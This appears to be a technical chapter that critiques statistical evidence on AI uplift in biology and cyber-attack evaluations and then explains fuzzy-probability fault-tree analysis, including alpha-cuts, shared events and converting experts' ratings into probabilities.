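Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe their study as the largest randomised trial in a physical laboratory of whether language models help novices with biology. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use language models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus, using non-pathogenic substitutes. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing the three core tasks of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

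Of the 77 people with language models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so language models could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. With so few people finishing, they estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure). The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference.

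The graded results look more favourable to the models. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with language models was ahead at 21 of them. The exception was the completion of cloning, for which the trial also had an easier, pre-registered milestone:

| Cloning result | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Milestone or better** | 18 of 76 (23.7%) | 22 of 77 (28.6%) |
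| **Full success** | 14 of 76 (18.4%) | 12 of 77 (15.6%) |

More people with language models reached the milestone, but fewer finished. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

To combine the steps of a task, Hong and colleagues used ordinal regression, which estimates a single odds ratio, r:

odds of reaching step j or beyond, with AI = r × the same odds without AI

The estimated probability that r exceeds 1 ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks. The formula assumes that AI changes the odds by the same factor at every step. But in the cloning table, the factor is 1.29 for the milestone and 0.82 for full success. A single r blends the two, so it can't show whether AI mainly helps people start or finish.

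Another model pooled the success rates of all five tasks. It estimated that language models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Its estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32, so it would be wrong to multiply the typical-task figure across the three core tasks, which would give 2.9.

The pooled estimate is post-hoc: Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Choosing an analysis at that point, even in good faith, gives researchers more chances to find a positive result by luck, and the stated interval doesn't account for this. Other models gave broadly similar pooled estimates, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of model. But the interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The estimate justifies running a larger trial, but it is a poor basis for claiming that uplift exists.

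The levels of a graded outcome must also be in order. In virus production, the published rates imply that 14 people with language models achieved full success but only 10 reached the supposedly easier milestone. At least four people therefore succeeded without reaching the milestone, so it can't serve as a lower level of the same scale. The two criteria used different measurements, and Hong and colleagues had relaxed the criterion for success after the study, before they knew which group each result came from.

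### Evidence since mid-2025

The participants used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and much stronger ones have come out since. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models yet.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) instead re-examines the records of the 2025 trial. Of the 77 people with language models, 60 requested materials for the cloning task, 33 used the right DNA fragments in their last attempt, 29 of those also used the right method, and 12 succeeded. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones.

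The recount changes where people appear to have got stuck. If 56 people had a workable plan, only 21% of them managed the hands-on work, but if only 29 had one, 41% managed it. So bad advice may have stopped more people than the original analysis suggested, and lack of manual skill may have stopped fewer. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. But the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so correct advice might not have brought the others up to 41%.

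Uplift is much larger on computer-based tasks. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Together with the laboratory trial, this suggests that AI helps more with planning than with physical work. But the two studies used different people and tasks, so their results shouldn't be placed on the same scale.

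Uplift can also mean time saved. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people worked on making a harmless piece of software run faster. With Anthropic's Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This speed-up compares two AI models, so the uplift over working without AI could be quite different. Saving time helps an attacker who risks discovery every day more than one with no deadline.

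### Two scores for one simulated attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reports both the average number of steps completed and how often a model finishes the whole attack. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

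Most of the gap between the two models' averages comes from the three attempts that finished. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps make about 220 steps in all, and the three finished attempts account for 96 of them. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. The overall average of 22 is about two thirds of the way through, but it's possible that no attempt stopped near there.

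A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. With ten attempts, the 95% interval for the finishing rate is 7% to 65% for three successes and 26% to 88% for six, so the apparent doubling could be due to chance. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation that the earlier version had never completed, which makes a real improvement more likely.

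Neither score measures harm. The simulated networks are small and undefended, the attacker starts with access, and the model is not penalised for triggering an alarm. If defenders had a 5% chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, a finishing rate of 60% would fall to about 12%. AISI says it is adding active defences to its tests.

### From uplift to expected damage

Murray and colleagues get from capability to harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyber attack. It distinguishes "volume uplift" (more attacks), "efficacy uplift" (a higher chance of success) and "target uplift" (larger or better-defended victims).

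These forms of uplift can have the same effect on expected damage but change its distribution differently. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of causing $1 million in damage, so the expected annual damage is $1 million. Doubling the number of attempts, the chance of success or the damage per success raises it to $2 million. Doubling the attempts or the chance of success raises the chance of at least one successful attack in a year from 63% to 87%, while each success still causes $1 million in damage. Doubling the damage per success leaves that chance at 63%, but each success then causes $2 million in damage.

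For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how the factors would change as AI systems did better on two benchmarks. Language models acting as experts provided estimates on a larger scale. The estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers.

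The cyber models produce a range of results as well as a single figure, but that range reflects the experts' uncertainty about the risk. "We are 90% confident that the expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion" is a different claim from "there is a 90% chance that this year's damage will exceed $1 billion". Severity classes describe the spread of possible losses, which remains even when the expected loss is known exactly. Service B, for example, would still have a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing $1 billion.

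Murray and colleagues describe other models that use grades. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) combine severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with bands of likelihood in a ten-level risk matrix. Righetti (2025) starts from partial uplift, such as a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science students able to make a dangerous pathogen, and estimates how much more likely this makes an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. Such an estimate depends on how many of those students would attempt an attack, which laboratory trials cannot measure.

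### Developers' capability levels as states

AI developers already sort their models into levels. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses "High" for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for those that could open up new ones. Anthropic's CB-1 covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. To work as states in a multi-state tree, these levels would have to meet the tests for a usable state, including that each level is observable and has similar consequences throughout. They would also have to be ordered if the tree treats one as worse than another.

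The definitions don't guarantee the order that the names suggest. Helping a beginner make a known weapon might require patient instruction in laboratory work, while helping an expert devise a new one might require original ideas. A specialised design tool could help the expert without being able to help the beginner. The possible states would then form a diamond, like those of the content filter, with "known only" and "novel only" side by side. A general-purpose model that improves at everything may well reach CB-1 first, but that is an assumption about how models develop.

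Observing a level is harder still, because nobody can test a model by letting people build weapons with it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google increased their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models might help novices develop biological weapons. This is a sensible reason for caution, but a level assigned on this basis depends on the evidence as well as the model. Two identical models could be assigned different levels because one developer tested more thoroughly. Treating the assigned level as the true capability in a fault tree would confuse uncertainty with degree, as in the fever example.

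A test's result also depends on who uses the model. Hindustan Times reports that on a test of practical virology problems, experts averaged 22%, novices using language models averaged 28%, and the latest models working alone averaged 55% to 61%. The novices evidently did not use their models' full abilities, so a developer who tested only novices would underestimate what a more skilled user could do with a model.

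The weakest part of grading models by capability is the link to harm. Murray and colleagues object that capability thresholds measure a source of risk instead of the risk itself. A model available to everyone and an equally capable one restricted to a few vetted testers would be assigned the same level, although far more attackers could use the first. People can also disagree about how dangerous a model is even when test scores are similar. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to launch an effort costing more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks.

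A capability level fits better into a fault tree as a condition, like fog in the robot example. Each level would have its own exceedance probabilities for harm, which would also depend on the safeguards and on who has access. Estimating these probabilities would take records of actual attacks. Murray and colleagues say there is little data on harm directly linked to AI, which makes risk models of this kind hard to check.

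## Fuzzy numbers in place of exact probabilities

The calculations so far have needed an exact probability for every basic event or component state, but engineers often can't supply one. If a component has never failed, there are no failures to count, and if its environment changes, old records may no longer apply. *Fault-Tree Analysis by Fuzzy Probability* (Tanaka, Fan, Lai and Toguchi, 1983) starts from this problem. It keeps the tree and its gates but lets the probability of each basic event be a fuzzy number, which analysts usually derive from experts' words such as "low" or "very high".

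### Triangles and trapezoids

The simplest common fuzzy number is triangular, and three values define it. In (0.01, 0.02, 0.05), the probability 0.02 fits best and has membership 1. Membership falls in a straight line on each side, reaching 0 at 0.01 and at 0.05. For a triangular number (a, b, c), the membership of a value x is

(x − a) / (b − a) if x is between a and b

(c − x) / (c − b) if x is between b and c

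and 0 everywhere else. The value 0.035 is halfway between 0.02 and 0.05, so its membership is 0.5.

A trapezoidal number has four values and a flat top. For example, (0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05) gives full membership to every value from 0.02 to 0.03, which suits an analyst who has no reason to prefer one value in that range. If the sides are vertical, the number is just an interval. Dang and colleagues use this to treat interval probabilities as a special case of fuzzy ones.

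### The extension principle

Lotfi Zadeh, who introduced fuzzy sets in 1965, also supplied the usual rule for calculating with them, called the extension principle. To find the membership of an output value y, the analyst considers every combination of input values that produces y. Each combination counts only as much as its worst-fitting value, and y gets the membership of the best combination:

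μ(y) = the largest min(μ₁(p₁), …, μₙ(pₙ)) among all p₁, …, pₙ that produce y

Here μᵢ is the membership function of input i. Dang and colleagues apply the rule to the road trip. They give the phone a failure probability of 0.8, with membership 1, or 0.5, with membership 0.7, and keep the car's exact probability of 0.46. The trip then fails with probability 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.368, with membership 1, or 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.23, with membership 0.7.

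With triangular inputs, infinitely many combinations can produce the same output. Suppose an AND gate has two independent inputs with probabilities (0.01, 0.02, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.10, 0.30), and the analyst wants the membership of 0.007. One pair with this product is 0.028 and 0.25, which have memberships 0.73 and 0.25. The pair's membership is the lower of the two, 0.25. Another pair is 0.035 and 0.20, which both have membership 0.5. No pair with this product has a higher membership, because two values with memberships above 0.5 must be below 0.035 and 0.20, and their product would be below 0.007. The membership of 0.007 is therefore 0.5.

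### Alpha-cuts

The same reasoning leads to a much faster method. The alpha-cut of a fuzzy number is the set of all values whose membership is at least alpha. For a triangular number it is the interval

[a + α(b − a), c − α(c − b)]

To get an alpha-cut of the output of an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the lower ends of the inputs' cuts together, then does the same with the upper ends. The last column of this table shows a common shortcut, which multiplies only the three defining values and assumes that the result is again a triangle:

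| Alpha | First input | Second input | Exact product | Triangular shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.0005 to 0.015 | 0.0005 to 0.015 |
| **0.5** | 0.015 to 0.035 | 0.075 to 0.20 | 0.001125 to 0.007 | 0.00125 to 0.0085 |
| **1** | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The row for 0 gives the outer limits of each number. The shortcut is right at the peak and the outer limits but wrong in between, because the true product has curved sides. The upper end of the true product is (0.05 − 0.03α) × (0.30 − 0.20α), which has an α² term when multiplied out. At alpha 0.5, the shortcut puts the upper end 21% too high.

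The error grows with the number of inputs. If an AND gate has three independent inputs that are each (0.05, 0.10, 0.30), the exact upper end at alpha 0.5 is 0.2³ = 0.008, while the shortcut gives 0.014.

The shortcut overestimates the probability at an AND gate but underestimates it at an OR gate. With the two inputs in the table, an OR gate has an exact cut of 0.0889 to 0.228 at alpha 0.5, and the shortcut gives 0.0888 to 0.2265. The difference is small here, but an analyst can't assume that the shortcut always errs on the safe side, even though Dang and colleagues say that such approximations generally overestimate the probability of the top event.

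Alpha-cuts also make it easy to combine fuzzy numbers of different shapes, since a triangle and a trapezoid both become lists of intervals. The only complication for an OR gate is that subtracting an interval from 1 swaps its ends. If an event's probability is between 0.01 and 0.05, the probability that it doesn't occur is between 0.95 and 0.99.

Fuzzy inputs do not relax the assumption that basic events are independent. In the fog example, each detector missed 1% of hazards on average, and both missed together 9.1 times in 10,000. If an analyst entered each miss rate as (0.005, 0.01, 0.02) and multiplied, the result would reach at most 0.02 × 0.02, or 4 in 10,000, so the true figure would have membership 0. If the analyst knew both miss rates exactly but nothing about how the detectors' misses are related, the probability of a joint miss could still be anywhere from 0 to 1%. Jacob, Dubois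 and colleagues, in *Estimating Probability of Failure of a Complex System Based on Partial Information*, describe this problem as typical of aircraft maintenance, where there are too few failures of each component to estimate its own probability, and even fewer joint failures from which to estimate a correlation.

### When an event appears twice

Replacing each arithmetic operation with its fuzzy version, gate by gate, works if every basic event appears only once in the tree. Otherwise the calculation can give the same event two different probabilities at once. Suresh, Babar and Venkat Raj (1996), in *Uncertainty in fault tree analysis*, report that the earliest fuzzy methods could not handle repeated events.

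The problem arises even with plain intervals. *Uncertainty handling in quantitative BDD-based fault-tree analysis by interval computation* (Jacob, Dubois and Cardoso, 2011) illustrates it with x + (1 − x), where x is somewhere between 0 and 1. The sum is always 1. But if a program computes the interval for 1 − x and adds it to the interval for x as if the two were unrelated, the result runs from 0 to 2.

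An OR gate shows how this affects a fault tree. Suppose event A has a probability a between 0.3 and 0.8, and event B has a probability b between 0.4 and 0.6. Three formulas for "A or B" are equivalent for ordinary numbers, but Jacob and colleagues get a different interval from each:

| Formula | Interval |
|---|---|
| 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| a + b(1 − a) | 0.38 to 1.22 |
| a + b − ab | 0.22 to 1.28 |

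Only the first is right, because a and b each appear in it only once. The other two include probabilities above 1. This is a problem for binary decision diagrams, the standard tool for trees with shared events, because they use the second formula. A binary decision diagram branches on whether A has occurred, so it needs both a and 1 − a.

Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024) ran into a related difficulty in *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized*. They defined the top event's fuzzy probability exactly and gave a method that computes it with alpha-cuts, but only for trees without shared events. They considered extending decision diagrams directly to handle the general case and found a counterexample to that approach.

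In their example, a system fails if event v occurs or if events u and w both occur. u and w each have a probability of exactly 0.5. The probability of v is either 0 or 1, both with full membership. If it is 0, the system fails with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and if it is 1, the system is certain to fail. The correct fuzzy result therefore contains only 0.25 and 1. But v appears twice in the decision diagram, on the branch where u has occurred and on the branch where it hasn't. A node-by-node calculation can treat v as impossible on one branch and certain on the other, which adds two results that can't happen, 0.5 and 0.75.

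Dang and colleagues trace the error to the distributive law, a(b + c) = ab + ac. The law holds for ordinary numbers but can fail for fuzzy numbers, because a appears twice in ab + ac and can take a different value each time. The usual proof that decision diagrams work depends on this law. In 2024, Dang and colleagues left the case of shared events as an open problem.

### Two ordinary calculations for each cut

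The solution they published in 2025 avoids fuzzy arithmetic altogether. Let U be the ordinary function that turns exact basic probabilities into the probability of the top event. For any tree built from AND and OR gates, Dang and colleagues proved that

alpha-cut of the top event = [U(all lower ends), U(all upper ends)]

For each value of alpha needed, an analyst can run any existing fault tree program twice, once with every basic event at the lower end of its cut and once with every basic event at the upper end. Each run uses ordinary numbers, so a shared event has the same probability wherever it appears.

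The extension principle implies that an output value has membership of at least alpha exactly when some combination of inputs, each with membership of at least alpha, produces it. The output's alpha-cut is therefore the set of values U takes as the inputs vary within their own alpha-cuts.

The next part is monotonicity, which means that raising the probability of a basic event never lowers the probability of the top event. Suppose we draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each basic event, and the event occurs if the number is no greater than its probability. If the probabilities rise and the draws stay the same, every basic event that occurred before still occurs, and others may occur too. In a tree of AND and OR gates, additional failures never make the system work again, so every set of draws that caused the top event still causes it, and its probability can't have fallen. The smallest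 result therefore comes from the lower ends and the largest from the upper ends.

Finally, U is a polynomial and has no jumps, so it takes every value between these two results.

The theorem requires every cut of every input to be a single closed interval. Triangles, trapezoids and intervals satisfy this, but the probability in the 2024 counterexample does not, because it can only be 0 or 1. For that input, the two runs would give the whole interval from 0.25 to 1, when the only possible values are 0.25 and 1. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the counterexample, and it covers the fuzzy numbers that analysts use in practice.

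Jacob and colleagues had already explained the basic idea in their paper on partial information. Alpha-cuts reduce fuzzy probabilities to intervals, and a monotone system then needs only two calculations. Dang and colleagues added a precise definition, a complete proof and tests on large trees.

The tests used 125 randomly generated trees with an average of 239 nodes. Each basic probability p became the triangle (0.8p, p, 1.2p), and computing 10 alpha-cuts took 20 runs of the ordinary algorithm. Every tree took less than 3 seconds. These times show that the method is fast, and its accuracy follows from the proof. Wider triangles would not slow it down, because the number of runs depends only on the number of cuts.

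### A reactor protection system

Suresh and colleagues used alpha-cuts on a simplified fault tree for a nuclear reactor's protection system, which has nine basic events. For each event they had a median probability and an error factor, as in NASA's data on the Space Shuttle. They divided the median by the error factor to get the triangle's lower end, and multiplied the two to get its upper end. The probability of the top event, in failures per million, came out as follows:

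| Alpha | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2.3 | 833 |
| **0.5** | 15.5 | 321 |
| **0.9** | 30.1 | 73.6 |
| **1** | 34.3 | 34.3 |

Suresh and colleagues also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, treating each basic probability as a random quantity. In 1,200 trials, the middle 90% of the results ran from 13.2 to 335 per million. They note that the fuzzy range at alpha 0.9 is much narrower. However, alpha is not a confidence level, and the cut at 0.9 is narrower because it includes only values near the peak rather than most of the results. The simulated interval is closest to the cut at 0.5 in this example, but that may not be true for another tree.

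The fuzzy number also peaks below the simulation's median. The peak is 34.3 per million, the result when every basic event has its median probability, and the simulation's median is 60.8 per million. The simulation's median is higher because an error factor of 10 allows a probability to range from a tenth of its median to ten times its median, and the high values add more to the total than the low values take away. Reporting only the peak would therefore make the risk look lower than it does in the simulation.

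Alpha-cuts can also show where better data would help most. Suresh and colleagues replaced one triangle at a time with its exact median and measured how far the ends of the top event's cuts moved. The event with the most influence on the system could cause the top event by itself, but two other events, with an error factor of 10 and higher medians, contributed more to the uncertainty. An engineer who wants a narrower result should therefore collect data on those two first.

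### Without monotonicity

Two runs are not enough for a system that can recover when something else fails. Jacob and colleagues describe a subsystem with many sensors and a statistical test that switches to a backup if the readings look wrong. If one sensor fails, the overall statistic may not change enough to trigger the switch, so the subsystem keeps using a false reading. If all the sensors fail, the test switches to the backup.

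The content filter with a scorer and a threshold behaves similarly. It works if the scorer reads low and the threshold is lowered to match, or if neither is the case. Suppose the two conditions are independent, with probabilities a and b:

filter works: ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Jacob and colleagues evaluate this formula for a between 0.3 and 0.8 and b between 0.4 and 0.6. The result ranges from 0.44, when a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, to 0.56, when both are at their upper ends. Setting both to their lower ends gives 0.54, so comparing only the two lower ends with the two upper ends makes the uncertainty look negligible. Interval arithmetic applied one operation at a time gives a range that is too wide, from 0.2 to 0.9.

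Finding the exact range requires calculating the result at all four combinations of endpoints. These are enough because the result changes linearly with each probability when the others are fixed, so its minimum and maximum occur at endpoints. The number of combinations doubles with every component that breaks monotonicity, from 4 for two components to about a million for twenty. Jacob and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast for every large system of this kind.

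Affine arithmetic is a compromise, and *An Imprecise Fault Tree Approach To Quantifying Reliability Bounds* applies it to fault trees. The method represents each uncertain value as a centre plus a labelled deviation. If x is 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is between −1 and 1, then 1 − x is 0.5 − 0.5e. Adding the two cancels e and gives exactly 1, whereas ordinary interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 2. Products of deviations don't cancel as neatly, so the bounds for a large tree can still be too wide.

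### Fuzzy probabilities for several states

Fuzzy numbers can also replace exact values in multi-state models. Ding, Zuo and colleagues (2008) point out in *Fuzzy Multi-State Systems* that highly reliable equipment may not provide enough data to estimate the probabilities or performance levels of its states.

Making the state probabilities fuzzy brings back the problem with x and 1 − x, now spread over several states, because a component's state probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose an analyst describes detector A, one of the delivery robot's two hazard detectors, as follows:

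- failed: (0.01, 0.02, 0.05)
- weak: (0.05, 0.10, 0.20)
- good: (0.80, 0.88, 0.92)

The three peaks add up to 1, but the lower limits add up to 0.86 and the upper limits to 1.17. A detector is always in exactly one state, so its state probabilities must add up to 1. Running the calculation with all the lower limits, or all the upper limits, would therefore model an impossible detector.

To see the effect, keep B's exact probabilities of 0.10 for failed, 0.20 for weak and 0.70 for good. The robot misses a hazard if A has failed and B is failed or weak, or if A is weak and B has failed:

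missed = 0.30 × P(A failed) + 0.10 × P(A weak)

timely = 0.70 × P(A weak) + 0.90 × P(A good)

The next table compares the outer limits of the results when the analyst chooses A's extremes separately and when the probabilities have to add up to 1:

| Outcome | Extremes chosen separately | Probabilities add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed hazard** | 0.008 to 0.035 | 0.010 to 0.030 |
| **Timely warning** | 0.755 to 0.968 | 0.825 to 0.877 |

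Choosing the extremes separately makes the range for a timely warning four times as wide as it should be. This error is conservative, since the wider ranges contain the correct ones, but it makes the model look far less informative than it is.

### Bounds on cumulative probabilities

In a monotone system, the analyst can avoid the problem by bounding cumulative probabilities instead. For detector A, these are the probability that it has failed and the probability that it is weak or has failed. The first is already on the list. The second is 1 minus the probability that A is good, so its fuzzy number is (0.08, 0.12, 0.20).

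Both cumulative probabilities can be at their upper limits together. If A fails with probability 0.05 and is at most weak with probability 0.20, then it is weak with probability 0.15 and good with probability 0.80, all within the analyst's original limits. At the lower limits, the probabilities are 0.01 for failed, 0.07 for weak and 0.92 for good. Subtraction gives the probabilities of weak and good, so the total is always 1. The only constraint on the cumulative bounds is that a bound for "failed" must not exceed the matching bound for "at most weak".

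Monotonicity then does the same work as in the two-state theorem, because a component that improves at every level never makes the system worse. The lower limits describe the best version of A that the analyst considers possible, and the upper limits describe the worst. Two ordinary multi-state calculations, one for each version, give the limits for the robot:

best version of A: missed = 0.30 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.07 = 0.010

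worst version of A: missed = 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.030

These match the correct limits in the table. At alpha 0.5, the probability that A has failed is between 0.015 and 0.035, and the probability that it is at most weak is between 0.10 and 0.16. The same two calculations give a probability of a missed hazard between 0.013 and 0.023. At alpha 1, they give 0.016, the figure from the original exact model. If B were also fuzzy, the analyst would combine the best version of A with the best version of B, and the worst with the worst. The number of calculations would stay the same however many detectors the robot had.

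A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of bounds on cumulative probabilities. *Hybrid Universal Generating Function for the Reliability Assessment of Multi-State Systems* extends the polynomial method to components that are partly random and partly fuzzy, and extracts p-boxes for the whole system from the result.

The two runs give limits for outcomes of the form "this level or worse" or "this level or better", but generally not for a state in the middle. The best version of A is weak with probability 0.07 and the worst with probability 0.15, but the analyst's numbers allow any probability from 0.05 to 0.19. A detector can become less likely to be weak either by improving to good or by declining to failed, so neither the best version nor the worst gives the lowest or highest probability of being weak.

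The method also needs a single ranking of the states, which the content filter that can block too much or too little doesn't have. If its two fault probabilities are uncertain but their total is known, moving probability from one fault to the other makes the filter neither better nor worse overall, so there is no worst version to run. With a separate tree for each top event, the worst version for "dangerous request gets through" differs from the worst version for "harmless request refused", and the same filter can't be both.

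## Turning experts' words into failure probabilities

To build fuzzy numbers like those in the last section, an analyst asks experts questions such as "How likely is this valve to fail?" The experts answer by picking from a short list of words. The analyst turns the words into fuzzy numbers, combines them, and often reduces the result to a single probability that an ordinary fault tree can use.

The case for asking experts for words instead of numbers is partly psychological. *Potential Applications of Fuzzy Sets in Industrial Safety Engineering* argues that numerical estimates take more mental effort, which makes people more prone to bias. It also acknowledges that the words are usually vague and may be hard to match to numbers. In the doctoral thesis *Framework, Approach and System of Intelligent Fault Tree Analysis for Nuclear Safety* (University of Technology Sydney, 2013), Purba adds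 that experts are more comfortable with "a low possibility" than with a figure such as 0.0015.

### Three experts and one valve

One of Purba's examples is the emergency cooling system of a nuclear reactor. In an accident, a valve has to open to let water into the reactor. Purba supposes that the valve has no failure records and that three experts rate it. The procedure has six steps, and the analyst has a choice to make at almost every one:

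1. Choose a scale. Purba uses five words here, from "very low" to "very high". Engineers commonly use between four and seven.
2. Assign a fuzzy number to each word. In the example, "low" is the triangle (0.1, 0.25, 0.4) and "medium" is the trapezoid (0.34, 0.40, 0.58, 0.64). These are positions on a scale of possibility, not probabilities, so "low" does not mean a 25% chance of failure.
3. Ask the experts. Two answer "low" and one answers "medium".
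4. Weight the experts and combine their answers. If Aᵢ is the fuzzy number for expert i's answer and wᵢ is that expert's weight, the combined number is (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃). The analyst applies this to each defining value in turn, writing the triangle as (0.1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.4) so that it has four values too. Equal weights give (0.18, 0.30, 0.36, 0.48).
5. Defuzzify, which means reducing the fuzzy number to one ordinary number, the possibility score. The most familiar method takes the centroid, the point at which the area under the membership function would balance. For this symmetrical trapezoid it is the midpoint, 0.33.
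6. Convert the score to a probability. Onisawa's formula, explained below, gives 0.0012.

The analyst also has to choose what the question covers, because "How likely is the valve to fail?" could refer to one attempt to open it, one year or the life of the plant. If three experts make different assumptions, the analyst can't sensibly combine their answers.

Purba's own result for the valve is 0.0072, six times as high. One reason is that he mistakenly averages one "low" with one "medium", although two experts answered "low", which in effect counts the third expert twice. The larger reason is that he defuzzifies using the centroid's distance from the origin, √(x² + y²), rather than its horizontal position, x. The centroid's height, y, depends on the shape of the fuzzy number and is not a measure of how likely the valve is to fail, but including it raises the score.

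The next table shows how the result changes with the analyst's choices when the experts' words stay the same. The last row uses a technique Purba developed, described below.

| Weights and defuzzification | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal weights, centroid** | 0.33 | 0.0012 |
| **Third expert counts double, centroid** | 0.37 | 0.0018 |
| **Equal weights, distance from origin** | 0.51 | 0.0054 |
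| **Equal weights, Purba's area technique** | 0.097 | 0.000015 |

The highest probability is nearly 370 times the lowest. Such differences can change what an engineer decides to fix. Purba assumes a failure probability of 0.0153 for the system's pump. The valve then accounts for 32% of the risk that the system fails if its own failure probability is 0.0072, but 7% if it is 0.0012.

Averaging can also hide a disagreement. Suppose one expert answers "very low", which is (0, 0.1, 0.2), and another answers "very high", which is (0.8, 0.9, 1.0). Their average is (0.4, 0.5, 0.6), which looks confident even though neither expert gave that answer. Converted separately, their answers correspond to probabilities of 0.000016 and 0.078, which differ by a factor of almost 5,000. When answers differ this much, an analyst should find out what one expert knows that the other doesn't before combining them.

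Experts' answers can be combined in many ways. Khungla, Singh and Kumar (2024), in *Interval-Valued Fuzzy Fault Tree Analysis through Qualitative Data Processing*, list five, including plain averages and methods based on the distance between opinions. For their studies of contaminated chemical cargo and ships that lose steering, they use similarity aggregation, which gives more influence to answers that resemble the others. This protects the result against a careless answer, but it also reduces the influence of a lone expert who noticed a danger the rest missed.

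### Onisawa's conversion

The formula in the last step turns a score s, which lies between 0 and 1, into a probability p:

p = 10^(−K), where K = 2.301 × ∛((1 − s) / s)

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0. Some other values are:

| Score | K | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 3.65 | 0.0002 |
| **0.5** | 2.30 | 0.005 |
| **0.8** | 1.45 | 0.036 |
| **0.95** | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Takehisa Onisawa developed the ideas behind it in research on human error. *An Approach to Failure Analysis Using Fuzzy Theory* (Onisawa and Sugeno, 1984) proposed replacing the failure rate in a fault tree with a fuzzy "likelihood of failure" and defined new AND and OR operations for it. *Performance Shaping Factors modelling using human error possibility and Fuzzy integrals* (Onisawa, 1986) introduced "error possibility", a fuzzy description based on the mean of a human error rate and its lower and upper bounds.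 Onisawa tested the model in experiments on a microcomputer, with five influences on performance: equipment, environment, personality, fatigue and attitude. His *ファジィ推論を用いた人間の信頼性評価* (1988; roughly, "assessing human reliability with fuzzy inference") estimated error possibility from task conditions, stress and aptitude.

Purba attributes the conversion to a 1988 paper by Onisawa and gives it in the opposite direction, from a rate to a score:

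s = 1 / (1 + (log₁₀(1/p) / 2.301)³)

The logarithm reflects the idea that human sensation is proportional to the logarithm of a physical quantity. The constant comes from human error rates. Purba reports a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for routine tasks. The formula assigns a score of 0.5, the middle of its scale, a probability of 5 in 1,000, which has a logarithm of −2.301.

Fault tree analysts run the formula backwards and apply it to valves and pumps, which assumes that a component with a middling score fails about as often as a person makes a mistake in a routine task. If components with middling scores failed ten times as often as that, the constant would be 1.301, and the valve's score of 0.33 would give a probability of 0.023 instead of 0.0012. To choose the right constant, the analyst has to know roughly how often the components fail, the information the experts' words were supposed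 to replace.

The formula is also badly suited to frequent failures. A failure probability of 10% needs a score of 0.924, and 50% needs 0.998, so all probabilities from 10% to 100% have to fit into the top 8% of the scale. On the five-word scale, "very high" has its centroid at 0.9, so even if every expert chose that word, the analyst would report a failure probability of about 8%. Experts using this scale couldn't express the 50% failure rate of the speech recogniser that got half of one group's calls wrong.

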